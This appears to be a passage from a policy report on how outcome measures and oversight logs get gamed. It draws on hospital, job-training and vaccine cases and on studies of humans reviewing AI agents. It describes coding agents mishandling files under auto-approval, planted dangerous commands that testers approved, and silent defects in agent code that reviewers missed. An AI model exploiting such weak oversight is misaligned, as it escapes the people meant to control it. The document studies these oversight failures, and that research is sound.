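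Using the method of the earlier studies, Dranove and colleagues also found that deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. But deaths did not fall among heart attack patients as a whole, most of whom never had the operation. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse, and the share of them readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. The deaths in the published rates were all real, but the rates still misled people because surgeons helped decide which patients had surgery, and only those patients' deaths could count.

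The one clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers at most four years, which is too short for weak surgeons to quit or for hospitals to invest much in skills. As a remedy for selection, Dranove and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes for everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who gets an operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness and showed no robust sign of selection, but their data were cruder and probably put little pressure on anyone.

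If a regulator counted errors only in claims that the AI system handled, a benefit office could select cases in the same way by sending difficult claims to a separate queue without AI. Counting errors in all claims would remove the reason to do so.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, has cut payments to hospitals when too many patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The penalties first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients, and the maximum rose from 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments to 3%. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) calculates the readmission rates from bills that the hospitals write.

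The unadjusted readmission rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016, according to MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare. The adjusted rates for the penalized conditions fell faster, and economists have argued ever since about how much of that decline was real.

Part of the decline in readmissions credited to Medicare's program came from a change to the hospital billing form. Until 2011 the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and then a new format allowed 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten. Two months later, 70% listed eleven or more. Patients therefore looked sicker in the records, even if no hospital was gaming the measure, and the formula expects more readmissions when patients are sicker. If a hospital has 20 readmissions and the formula expects 20, its ratio is 1. If extra diagnoses raise the expected number to 22, the ratio falls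 to 0.91 with the same 20 patients. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses, and 48% of the extra decline after the program's announcement disappeared. An earlier study in JAMA had put the share due to coding at 63%, according to Advisory Board (2019).

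Hospitals can also keep a patient in a bed "for observation". Medicare counts this as outpatient care, so it is neither a first stay nor a readmission. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, found that the readmission rate for the penalized conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points when these stays were left out, but by only 0.66 points when they were included. This looks like the relabeling of trolleys as beds in England, but the motive is less clear. Other Medicare rules were pushing hospitals toward observation at the time, and *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* finds that observation grew only slightly faster for the penalized conditions than for others. Whatever the motive, the official rate understated how often patients came back. At one large Milwaukee center, Pyakuryal,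 Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, found that 27% of returns within 30 days were emergency or observation visits, which don't count toward the penalty.

The most favorable evidence is *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021), which compares hospitals that had more to lose from the penalty with hospitals that had less. It estimates that hospitals' responses to the penalty explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. Better care accounts for about half of the fall, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. Ody and colleagues, by contrast, found no larger decline at penalized hospitals than at exempt ones after corrections, though they acknowledge that the program may have reduced readmissions everywhere. Both results are consistent with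 a real improvement of perhaps half the size first reported.

Turning patients away could also kill some of them. A study of over eight million hospital stays, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, found that deaths after discharge rose by about 0.2 percentage points among heart failure and pneumonia patients after Congress announced the program. MedPAC replies that heart failure deaths were already rising and had returned to their 2011 level by 2017, and Gupta finds that heart attack deaths fell. A general rise in deaths looks unlikely, but the question remains open for heart failure.

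CMS has kept correcting the formula. Since 2019 it has compared hospitals with others that treat similar shares of poor patients. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, argue that the formula still misses much illness. Where many healthier people join private Medicare plans, the patients left in traditional Medicare are sicker in ways that bills don't show. They estimate that adjusting for this would move $284–297 million in penalties between hospitals each year, more than half of the total. The estimate assumes that the share of patients in private plans is a good proxy for this unrecorded illness.

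### Job-training targets

American job-training centers could choose whom to count and when. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local centers trained poor and unemployed people, and a center that beat its target got a modest budget increase. The key measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the program, which the centers recorded themselves.

The law's real aim was to raise people's earnings above what they would have been without training. That is very hard to measure. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe an experiment that measured this gain at 16 centers by turning some applicants away at random. It took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million.

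Rewarding the employment rate gave centers a reason to enroll people who would have found work anyway, which economists call cream-skimming. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of a job without training and 85% with it, while another goes from 20% to 45%. The second gains five times as much from training, but the first raises the center's score far more. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) finds that centers did skim, although eligibility rules and people's own choices also shaped who enrolled. The government adjusted each center's target for the local economy and the kinds of people it served. *Curbing Creamskimming* (Courty, Kim and Marschke) finds that extra credit for enrolling particular groups brought more of them in, but left centers room to pick the people easiest to place within each group.

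The timing of the count caused as much trouble. Under an earlier program, centers had kept unemployed trainees on their books for two or three years so that they never counted as failures. The new rules required a center to close a case within 90 days of the last training session. Centers then immediately closed the cases of trainees who had jobs and kept the others open until day 90 in case they found work. Courty and Marschke calculate that the average employment rate would have been 20% lower if centers had measured employment on the last day of training.

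Centers also timed case closures around the end of the financial year. Suppose the target is 64%, and 195 of the 300 people who have left so far had jobs, which is 65%. If the center now closes the cases of ten unemployed trainees, its rate falls to 63% and it loses the award, so it waits until the next financial year. A center at 80% or 50% can close them immediately, because they won't affect whether it wins the award. Real centers did this, and those that did it most produced the smallest gains in earnings. Courty and Marschke infer from this that the maneuvering used up staff time that could have gone into training.

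In 1990 the government began to phase in measures of trainees' work and earnings over the three months after they left. In Courty and Marschke's survey of centers, nine of the eleven managers who answered on this point said their staff now followed trainees through those months. Some centers paid for childcare or clothing, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month, after which all contact stopped. Some of this surely helped people stay in work, so the new measures did some good even where centers aimed only to reach the three-month mark. But Koning and Heinrich (2013) found a similar limit in later welfare-to-work contracts that paid providers entirely by results. Job placements rose among the more employable clients, though their jobs lasted no longer.

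### Payments per vaccinated child

Starting in 2000, Gavi, an international vaccine fund, paid governments of poor countries $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments counted the children, and Gavi had auditors compare national reports with clinics' records before paying. This check would not expose a clinic whose records were wrong.

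Lim and colleagues (2008) compared the official counts with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about vaccinations and check the children's cards. In 51 participating countries, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children up to 2006, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi had paid about $290 million, but would have owed about $150 million based on the survey figures.

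Millions more children did get the vaccine, although the surveys can't show how many would have got it without the payments. The gap between official figures and surveys can also come from honest mistakes, since parents forget and clinics miscount. But Sandefur and Glassman (2015) found that the gap in African countries grew after the payments began, which suggests that the payments contributed. Gavi later replaced the scheme and made more use of household surveys. These are much harder for a health ministry to inflate, but a country may run one only every few years.

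### Conditions for a reliable outcome measure

The vaccination figures were least reliable where those who received the money also did the counting, so someone else should measure the outcome. Having an outsider calculate the result isn't enough if the organization still supplies the data, as hospitals' bills show.

An organization should also have little control over which cases count. By that standard, heart attack deaths are a much better measure than bypass deaths. They are also common. About a third of elderly heart attack patients in the American data died within a year. Rates for rarer events are unstable. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 3% has about an 8% chance of having six or more deaths in a year, at least double the true rate. This instability is part of why MedPAC wants Medicare to combine all conditions in one readmission measure.

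Finally, outcomes should be measured soon after the conduct. A measure that takes seven years is no use to a manager, but a snapshot on the last day of training is easy to manipulate. Including more cases can help by making a shorter measurement period workable. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) shortens the period for several death-rate measures from three years to two and adds patients from private plans, so the results are more current and still cover enough cases.

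### Outcomes an AI auditor could measure

Benefit decisions can meet these conditions fairly well, because claims are numerous and someone can decide them again within weeks. But the obvious outcome measures all need some protection against gaming.

| Outcome | How a firm could improve the figure without making fewer errors | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found later in approved cases | Stop looking for them | Outsiders decide a random sample again |
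| Successful appeals | Make it harder to appeal | Also sample refusals that nobody appealed |
| Incidents per thousand actions | Split each task into more logged actions | The regulator defines the unit, such as a decided claim |
| Time from error to discovery | Leave the hardest errors undiscovered | Share of independently sampled errors that the firm had found within 30 days |

An office that wrongly refuses 50 claims a year will have ten successful appeals if 20% of those claimants appeal and win. Moving the appeal form from the refusal letter to a page deep in its website might halve that number, even though the office still wrongly refuses 50 people. The office could also reverse a refusal as soon as an appeal arrives and log it as "reconsidered" so that it doesn't count as a successful appeal, much as a hospital can record a returning patient's stay as observation so that it doesn't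 count as a readmission.

The other ratios are just as easy to manipulate. Five incidents in 10,000 actions is a rate of 0.5 per thousand, but if the software starts to log each action as five steps, the rate drops to 0.1. An office that finds five errors after 2 days and five more after 60 has an average discovery time of 31 days. If it closes the team that found the later five, the average falls to 2 days.

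A random sample avoids most of this. If outsiders draw 400 past refusals, decide them again and find 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

Even a perfect count of wrong decisions doesn't show how good the human review is. Suppose one office's system gets 2 claims in 100 wrong and the office has no working review, while another's gets 10 wrong and caseworkers catch 8. Both offices send out 2 wrong decisions per 100 claims. Claimants are equally well off, so a regulator who cares only about wrong decisions can treat the offices alike. But if a software update makes the first office's system worse, its reviewers won't catch the additional errors. A regulator who wants protection against that also needs to measure the share of the system's errors that caseworkers catch.

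It would also help to collect an outcome measure for a year before attaching money to it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose looking for gaming by checking whether a measure's correlation with the true goal weakens once the measure is rewarded, and their data from a public organization fit that pattern. An auditor could use the same test to see whether appeals still track the error rate in the independent sample after money is attached.

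### Rare and severe failures

Outcome measures work much less well for the failures that people fear most. Suppose an AI agent causes one serious failure per 100,000 actions, and a firm runs 50,000 actions a year. If failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is

> (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 61%

If failures occur independently, a firm that averages one failure a year will still have a 37% chance of a clean year, so one clean year is weak evidence that a firm is safer than that. Among 100 firms that all average half that rate, or one failure every two years, about 61 would have no failure in a given year, 30 would have one and 9 would have two or more. A regulator who punished those nine as the worst performers would be punishing them for bad luck, because all 100 firms have the same underlying risk.

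Waiting for more data takes too long. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a regulator would need to see about 300,000 actions without a failure, which is six years of this firm's work. The firm will have replaced its AI model several times by then. For the worst harms, a penalty also comes too late and may be more than the firm can pay.

Near misses provide more data. If a second control blocks 100 dangerous actions for every one that gets through, the firm should have about 50 near misses a year, and a doubling to 100 would be unlikely to be chance. This only helps if near misses have the same causes as serious failures and the regulator hears about them, usually from the firm.

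### Penalties that discourage reporting

When reports bring penalties, the organizations that notice and admit the most problems look the worst. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she expected, apparently because their nurses felt safer reporting mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but larger studies confirm that hospital reports miss most harm. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of Medicare patients' records and found that the reports captured about 14% of harmful events. Staff often did not think an event was the kind they had to report, so fear was not the main reason for the gap.

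Air traffic control has clearer evidence of deliberate suppression. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that managers at the Dallas–Fort Worth radar facility had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, blaming pilots for controllers' errors or recording that nothing had gone wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then introduced a program that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment, and recorded controller errors rose by 53% between 2009 and 2010. The only way to tell more honest reporting from more errors was to look at centers where software had long detected errors automatically. The count there rose by 39%, so more honest reporting explains only part of the increase, and controllers were probably making more errors too.

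The FAA solved part of the problem for pilots in 1976 by having NASA collect their reports. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes their names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could similarly have one body collect reports of near misses and another issue fines.

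Firms will compare the cost of reporting an incident with the cost of hiding it. If a reported incident costs a firm $200,000 in penalties and a hidden one has a 10% chance of being discovered, a firm that cares only about money will report it only if the penalty for hiding it is above $2 million. Lowering the penalty for a reported incident to $20,000 brings that threshold down to $200,000. But if the regulator can't also learn of incidents from other sources, such as public complaints or other companies' records, the chance of discovery is close to zero and no realistic penalty for hiding them will be enough.

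## How people review AI output in practice

A regulator who plans to reward oversight logs should first find out how carefully people review AI output now, while few auditors read those logs. If review is already careless, firms won't need to fake much, because the clicks their staff make anyway will produce a complete log. Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers catch, and leaked documents, court cases and software records offer some evidence about real workplaces.

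### Hiring and lending with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

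About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from one that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of system they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their review did not filter out its bias. Those who decided without a system somewhat favored women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair system, and those who used the discriminatory one chose against women and against Italians.

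Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. A log of these decisions would show an override rate of around 45%, which an auditor would probably take as a sign of independent judgment. But the overrides partly reflected the professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant.

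The experiment took place online in the summer of 2023 with a few euros at stake, so it is weak evidence of how often people override AI at work. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so they might override AI less often in a real job.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

More recent experiments concern AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and hand over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each oversaw a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. For example, one program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge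 and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) and left the rest in the code they handed in. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, for example by running an example again or asking the agent to look over its own work. An oversight log that counted such steps would show extra checks in 92% of tasks, although participants caught the defect in about 40%. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were too general to expose the defect. In five more, the participant tested for the wrong problem, and in another five, the test exposed the defect but the participant misread the result.

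After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done and then completed three more.

| Tasks with a silent defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Tested a relevant requirement | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

The share of defects fixed nearly doubled while the share of tasks with extra checks stayed the same, so an auditor who counted only checks would have missed the improvement.

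Time spent on the task was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference was presumably time spent repairing the code. Typing speed and mouse movement were not useful indicators. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Software that logs activity as evidence of engagement could therefore rank reviewers who miss defects above those who catch them.

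The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in another task. Advanced programmers also fixed more defects than beginners (57% versus 17%), although each group had only six or seven people.

### What research had shown by 2022

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He found that most of the evidence contradicted the policies, because people could not reliably correct an algorithm's errors or biases. He also argued that the policies made officials feel safe adopting poor algorithms and let vendors and policymakers escape blame. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on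 it.

The newer experiments mostly support Green, but they also show more precisely where oversight fails. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants usually tried to check the work, and after one round of feedback they caught about half of the defects. That is still poor, but it suggests that oversight can improve with practice, so the general claim that people cannot oversee AI is too strong.

Gaube and colleagues add that reviewing single decisions is only one layer of oversight. Other people can look for patterns across weeks of decisions and have the system retrained or redesigned. For example, a benefit office whose caseworkers miss individual errors could still notice that its system rejects an unusually high number of people who have just lost their jobs. A log of approvals covers only the reviews of single decisions.

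### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

A well-known example of careless review outside the laboratory comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Its software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to deny. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that doctors signed off the denials in batches, without opening patients' files.

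Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool that helped pay doctors faster and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated. The software was closer to a lookup table than to modern AI, but the reviewing doctors were in the same position as a caseworker with an AI recommendation and an "approve" button.

The reporters got the 1.2-second figure from internal company documents. An auditor with the review times would have spotted the problem immediately, but it was not visible in the sign-offs alone, which showed a qualified doctor's name on each of the 300,000 denials. This supports logging review time, although firms may start to game that measure once they learn that auditors check it.

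### Symbolic review of Uber drivers' dismissals

Uber closed the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Some of the drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that their dismissals were automated. Their claim under Article 22 of the GDPR depended on how much people had been involved in the decisions. Uber said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted that account in 2021.

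In April 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the human involvement had been little more than a "purely symbolic" act. The employees had worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to be heard. Uber lost because it could not show the court what its reviewers had contributed or what qualified them to decide, not because a log had exposed the problem.

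An auditor who read only the approvals would probably have agreed with the lower court, since an employee had signed off on the dismissals. The appeal court required the company to produce evidence of the review itself, and an AI auditor could do the same.

Neither case shows how common such review is. One became public through leaked documents and the other through a lawsuit, and companies with careful reviewers rarely face leaks or lawsuits.

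### Coding agents that ask for permission

A coding agent often asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work.

The 97% approval rate alone shows little about whether people read the requests, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The approval rate for plans isn't a clean comparison either, because a user can reject a plan simply because they want something else. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early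 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who got through that many requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was announcing an automated check to replace the requests. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

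The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have stopped 943, raising the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

An auditor who read only the approvals would have seen that a person had consented to nearly every command. Only a planted test case showed how little that consent meant. In settings files, Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A log of the remaining requests would omit everything the agent did without asking.

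Developers' own accounts suggest several reasons for the clicking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the reports, the request did not tell the user what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is hidden in the script, and even a user who reads the request carefully may not find out what that code does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a firm shouldn't treat it as evidence that its staff trust the agent.

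Knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 70% of developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The knowledge itself may not make anyone careless, since people who use agents heavily probably both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also often approved some of its actions without close review. To judge how careful the review was, an auditor would therefore have to know whether a log recorded code review or action approval.

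### Fewer comments per line of code

Open-source projects publish their reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

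Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code improved, because reviewers would have less to criticize. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Changes probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. A firm that logged this interval as "review time" could report that its reviewers spent more than three times as long on each change, while their comments were getting shorter and fewer.

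Bodkin and colleagues found a larger decline in a study of open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Over the same period, humans kept reviewing about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, so an auditor who checked only that rate would have missed the decline in comments.

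Reviewers may be working as hard as before, with the decline in comments per line coming from the larger volume of code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If reviewers write the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate per line falls to 35% of what it was, close to the observed figure for AI-assisted code. If volume does explain the decline, giving reviewers less code would help more than telling them to concentrate.

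### What makes people review more carefully

One of the better-tested measures is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other designs that force people to think. Participants followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, and companies may dislike the extra work.

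This method also helps auditors, because the log records the reviewer's own first answer as well as the final decision. If caseworkers' first answers on benefit claims are no better than guesses, the auditor can tell that they are not reading the documents, without planting test cases. To save time, the office could require a first answer on only one claim in ten, provided that caseworkers can't predict which.

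Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions, and not just for completing the form, also helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors from relying on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The evidence on caseloads is mostly indirect. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Caseworkers would probably also use their time better this way, but an auditor who rewards the share of cases reviewed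 would give their office a lower score for it. If a caseworker has four hours for 240 claims, full coverage allows one minute each. Reviewing only the 60 riskiest claims allows four minutes each, but the logged review rate would be 25%.

Choosing what to review can also go wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports, from interviews with 17 experienced developers, that they too look for shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The same assumption let silent defects through in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

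Regular exposure to mistakes may keep reviewers alert. In that experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades quickly. If it does, planted errors would have to appear often to improve review.

### Whether documentation helps scrutiny

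None of these studies assigned some reviewers to write reasons and others not to, so they can't directly show whether documentation helps scrutiny or replaces it. They do suggest which kinds of documentation might help.

When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had tested a specific requirement of the task, they fixed 26 of 40 silent defects, compared with only 2 of 31 when they had not. If they had been required to log which requirement they tested and the result, they could not have done so honestly without running such a test. But the better programmers were probably more likely to run specific tests in the first place, so making everyone name one would not raise everyone's catch rate to 65%.

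Successful reviewers spent much of their time reading or thinking, and a form they had to fill in during that time could interrupt them. Asking for one specific fact at the end would be safer than asking for a running commentary.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend guidance on when to override AI and a way for reviewers to justify their overrides. A record of these justifications would help a firm find biased overrides, but asking for a reason only when reviewers disagree with the AI gives them an incentive to accept its recommendations. A caseworker with 60 claims to decide would have to write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but only click once to accept it. Asking for a reason on a random share of both kinds of decision would remove most of that incentive.

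### Telling inattention from gaming

The participants in the experiments had no audit to pass, and most developers who approve a coding agent's requests gain nothing from a tidy log. Fatigue, lack of skill, uninformative requests and too much to read explain their missed errors better than audit incentives do. The evidence therefore suggests that human review is often nominal even when nobody rewards the records, at least in software development, where most of the recent data come from.

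Cigna and Uber are closer to gaming, because both had a legal reason to involve a person. Cigna needed a doctor's decision, and its system let doctors give one in about a second. They worked that fast because of how the company had organized the work, not because a few of them were tired. But neither ProPublica's documents nor the Amsterdam judgment proves that managers meant to fake the reviews. They may have wanted only to save money and assumed that a signature was enough.

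To tell whether a firm is gaming its approval logs, an investigator would have to find out what managers knew and what they did next. When Anthropic found that its paid testers had approved most of the dangerous commands, it published the figure and changed the default. If another firm made the same discovery but kept the approval requests only because its customers' auditors count them, it would be gaming the logs, even though its developers' behavior would not have changed.

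## What AI audit and disclosure rules have produced so far

No law or audit scheme has yet rewarded oversight logs long enough for anyone to observe the gaming we would expect from the record of public services. But since 2023 some firms have had to publish audits of their AI systems or records of their moderation decisions, and the largest AI developers now publish figures about their own monitoring. Some firms have not complied with the rules, and others have done as little as the wording allows, though neither response is gaming in itself.

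### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.7 as long as it publishes the figure, though lawyers for rejected candidates may find it.

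For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell that employer from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

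The city's rule thus makes human involvement valuable to the employer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, without requiring proof of it. Suppose a recruiter gets 500 applications and interviews the 20 with the highest scores. The employer could call the interview its most important criterion, although software alone rejected the other 480 people.

Nearly all of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have posted nothing. Suppose 60 employers had tools that scored above 0.8 and 40 had tools that scored below. If 18 of the 60 posted their audits and none of the 40 did, every public audit would show a ratio above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern, but they couldn't test this without the unpublished audits. Hiding a required audit would be non-compliance, while redescribing the recruiter's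 role to escape the law, without changing how recruiters make decisions, would be closer to gaming.

The fines can add up, since each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1,500 after the first. But the city rarely looked for violations. The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer and worker protection department had relied on complaints and received two in about two years. Candidates can't easily complain about screening software if they don't know it was used on them. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's help line never reached the department.

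The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. They could not confirm these cases, partly because employers had discretion over scope, but the gap suggests that the department's figure was far too low.

Enforcement was so weak that employers had no need to game an audit, since posting nothing was cheaper than arranging a flattering one. The lack of known gaming in New York is therefore weak evidence of how employers would behave if the rules were enforced.

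### Moderation records in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced something closer to a public oversight log. When a large platform removes or restricts a user's post, it must state its reasons and send a copy to a database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision.

Trujillo and colleagues (2025) compared all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. X's entries attributed all its moderation decisions to people, but its transparency report also described automated moderation. An auditor who used the database alone to score platforms on their share of human decisions would have given X a perfect score.

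Such an error makes the platform look better, but it probably wasn't gaming. The act doesn't reward platforms for having people make the decisions, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the database's format did not fully suit what platforms had to report. Carelessness explains the entries at least as well as strategy does. The platforms also cited their own terms of service for nearly every decision and rarely cited a law. This is allowed and takes less work, so it is a fair example of thin compliance.

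*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) covers 1.58 billion moderation actions over eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024. It finds that earlier problems with the data persisted and that moderation did not change significantly around the election. The platforms may have changed nothing, or the entries may have been too coarse to show what they changed. Police forces in England and Wales recorded crime much better after inspectors had returned several times to compare their records with an independent one. Outside researchers have less to compare the platforms' entries with, and Burnat and Davidson note that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta have restricted the data access needed for independent checks.

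Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the figures for their transparency reports in a common format. That should remove some innocent reasons for mismatches, so any mismatches that remain should be more suspicious.

### Auditors hired by the platforms

The act also requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit every year, and the platform chooses the auditor. EY did the first audits of Google and Meta under the act, and it also audits the financial accounts of Meta and Google's parent company. KPMG did TikTok's first audit. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, restricts the auditor's other consulting work on the same matters, and requires a platform to change auditors after ten years in a row. Gujarat's old system had a stricter limit of three years, but its auditors still filed false reports.

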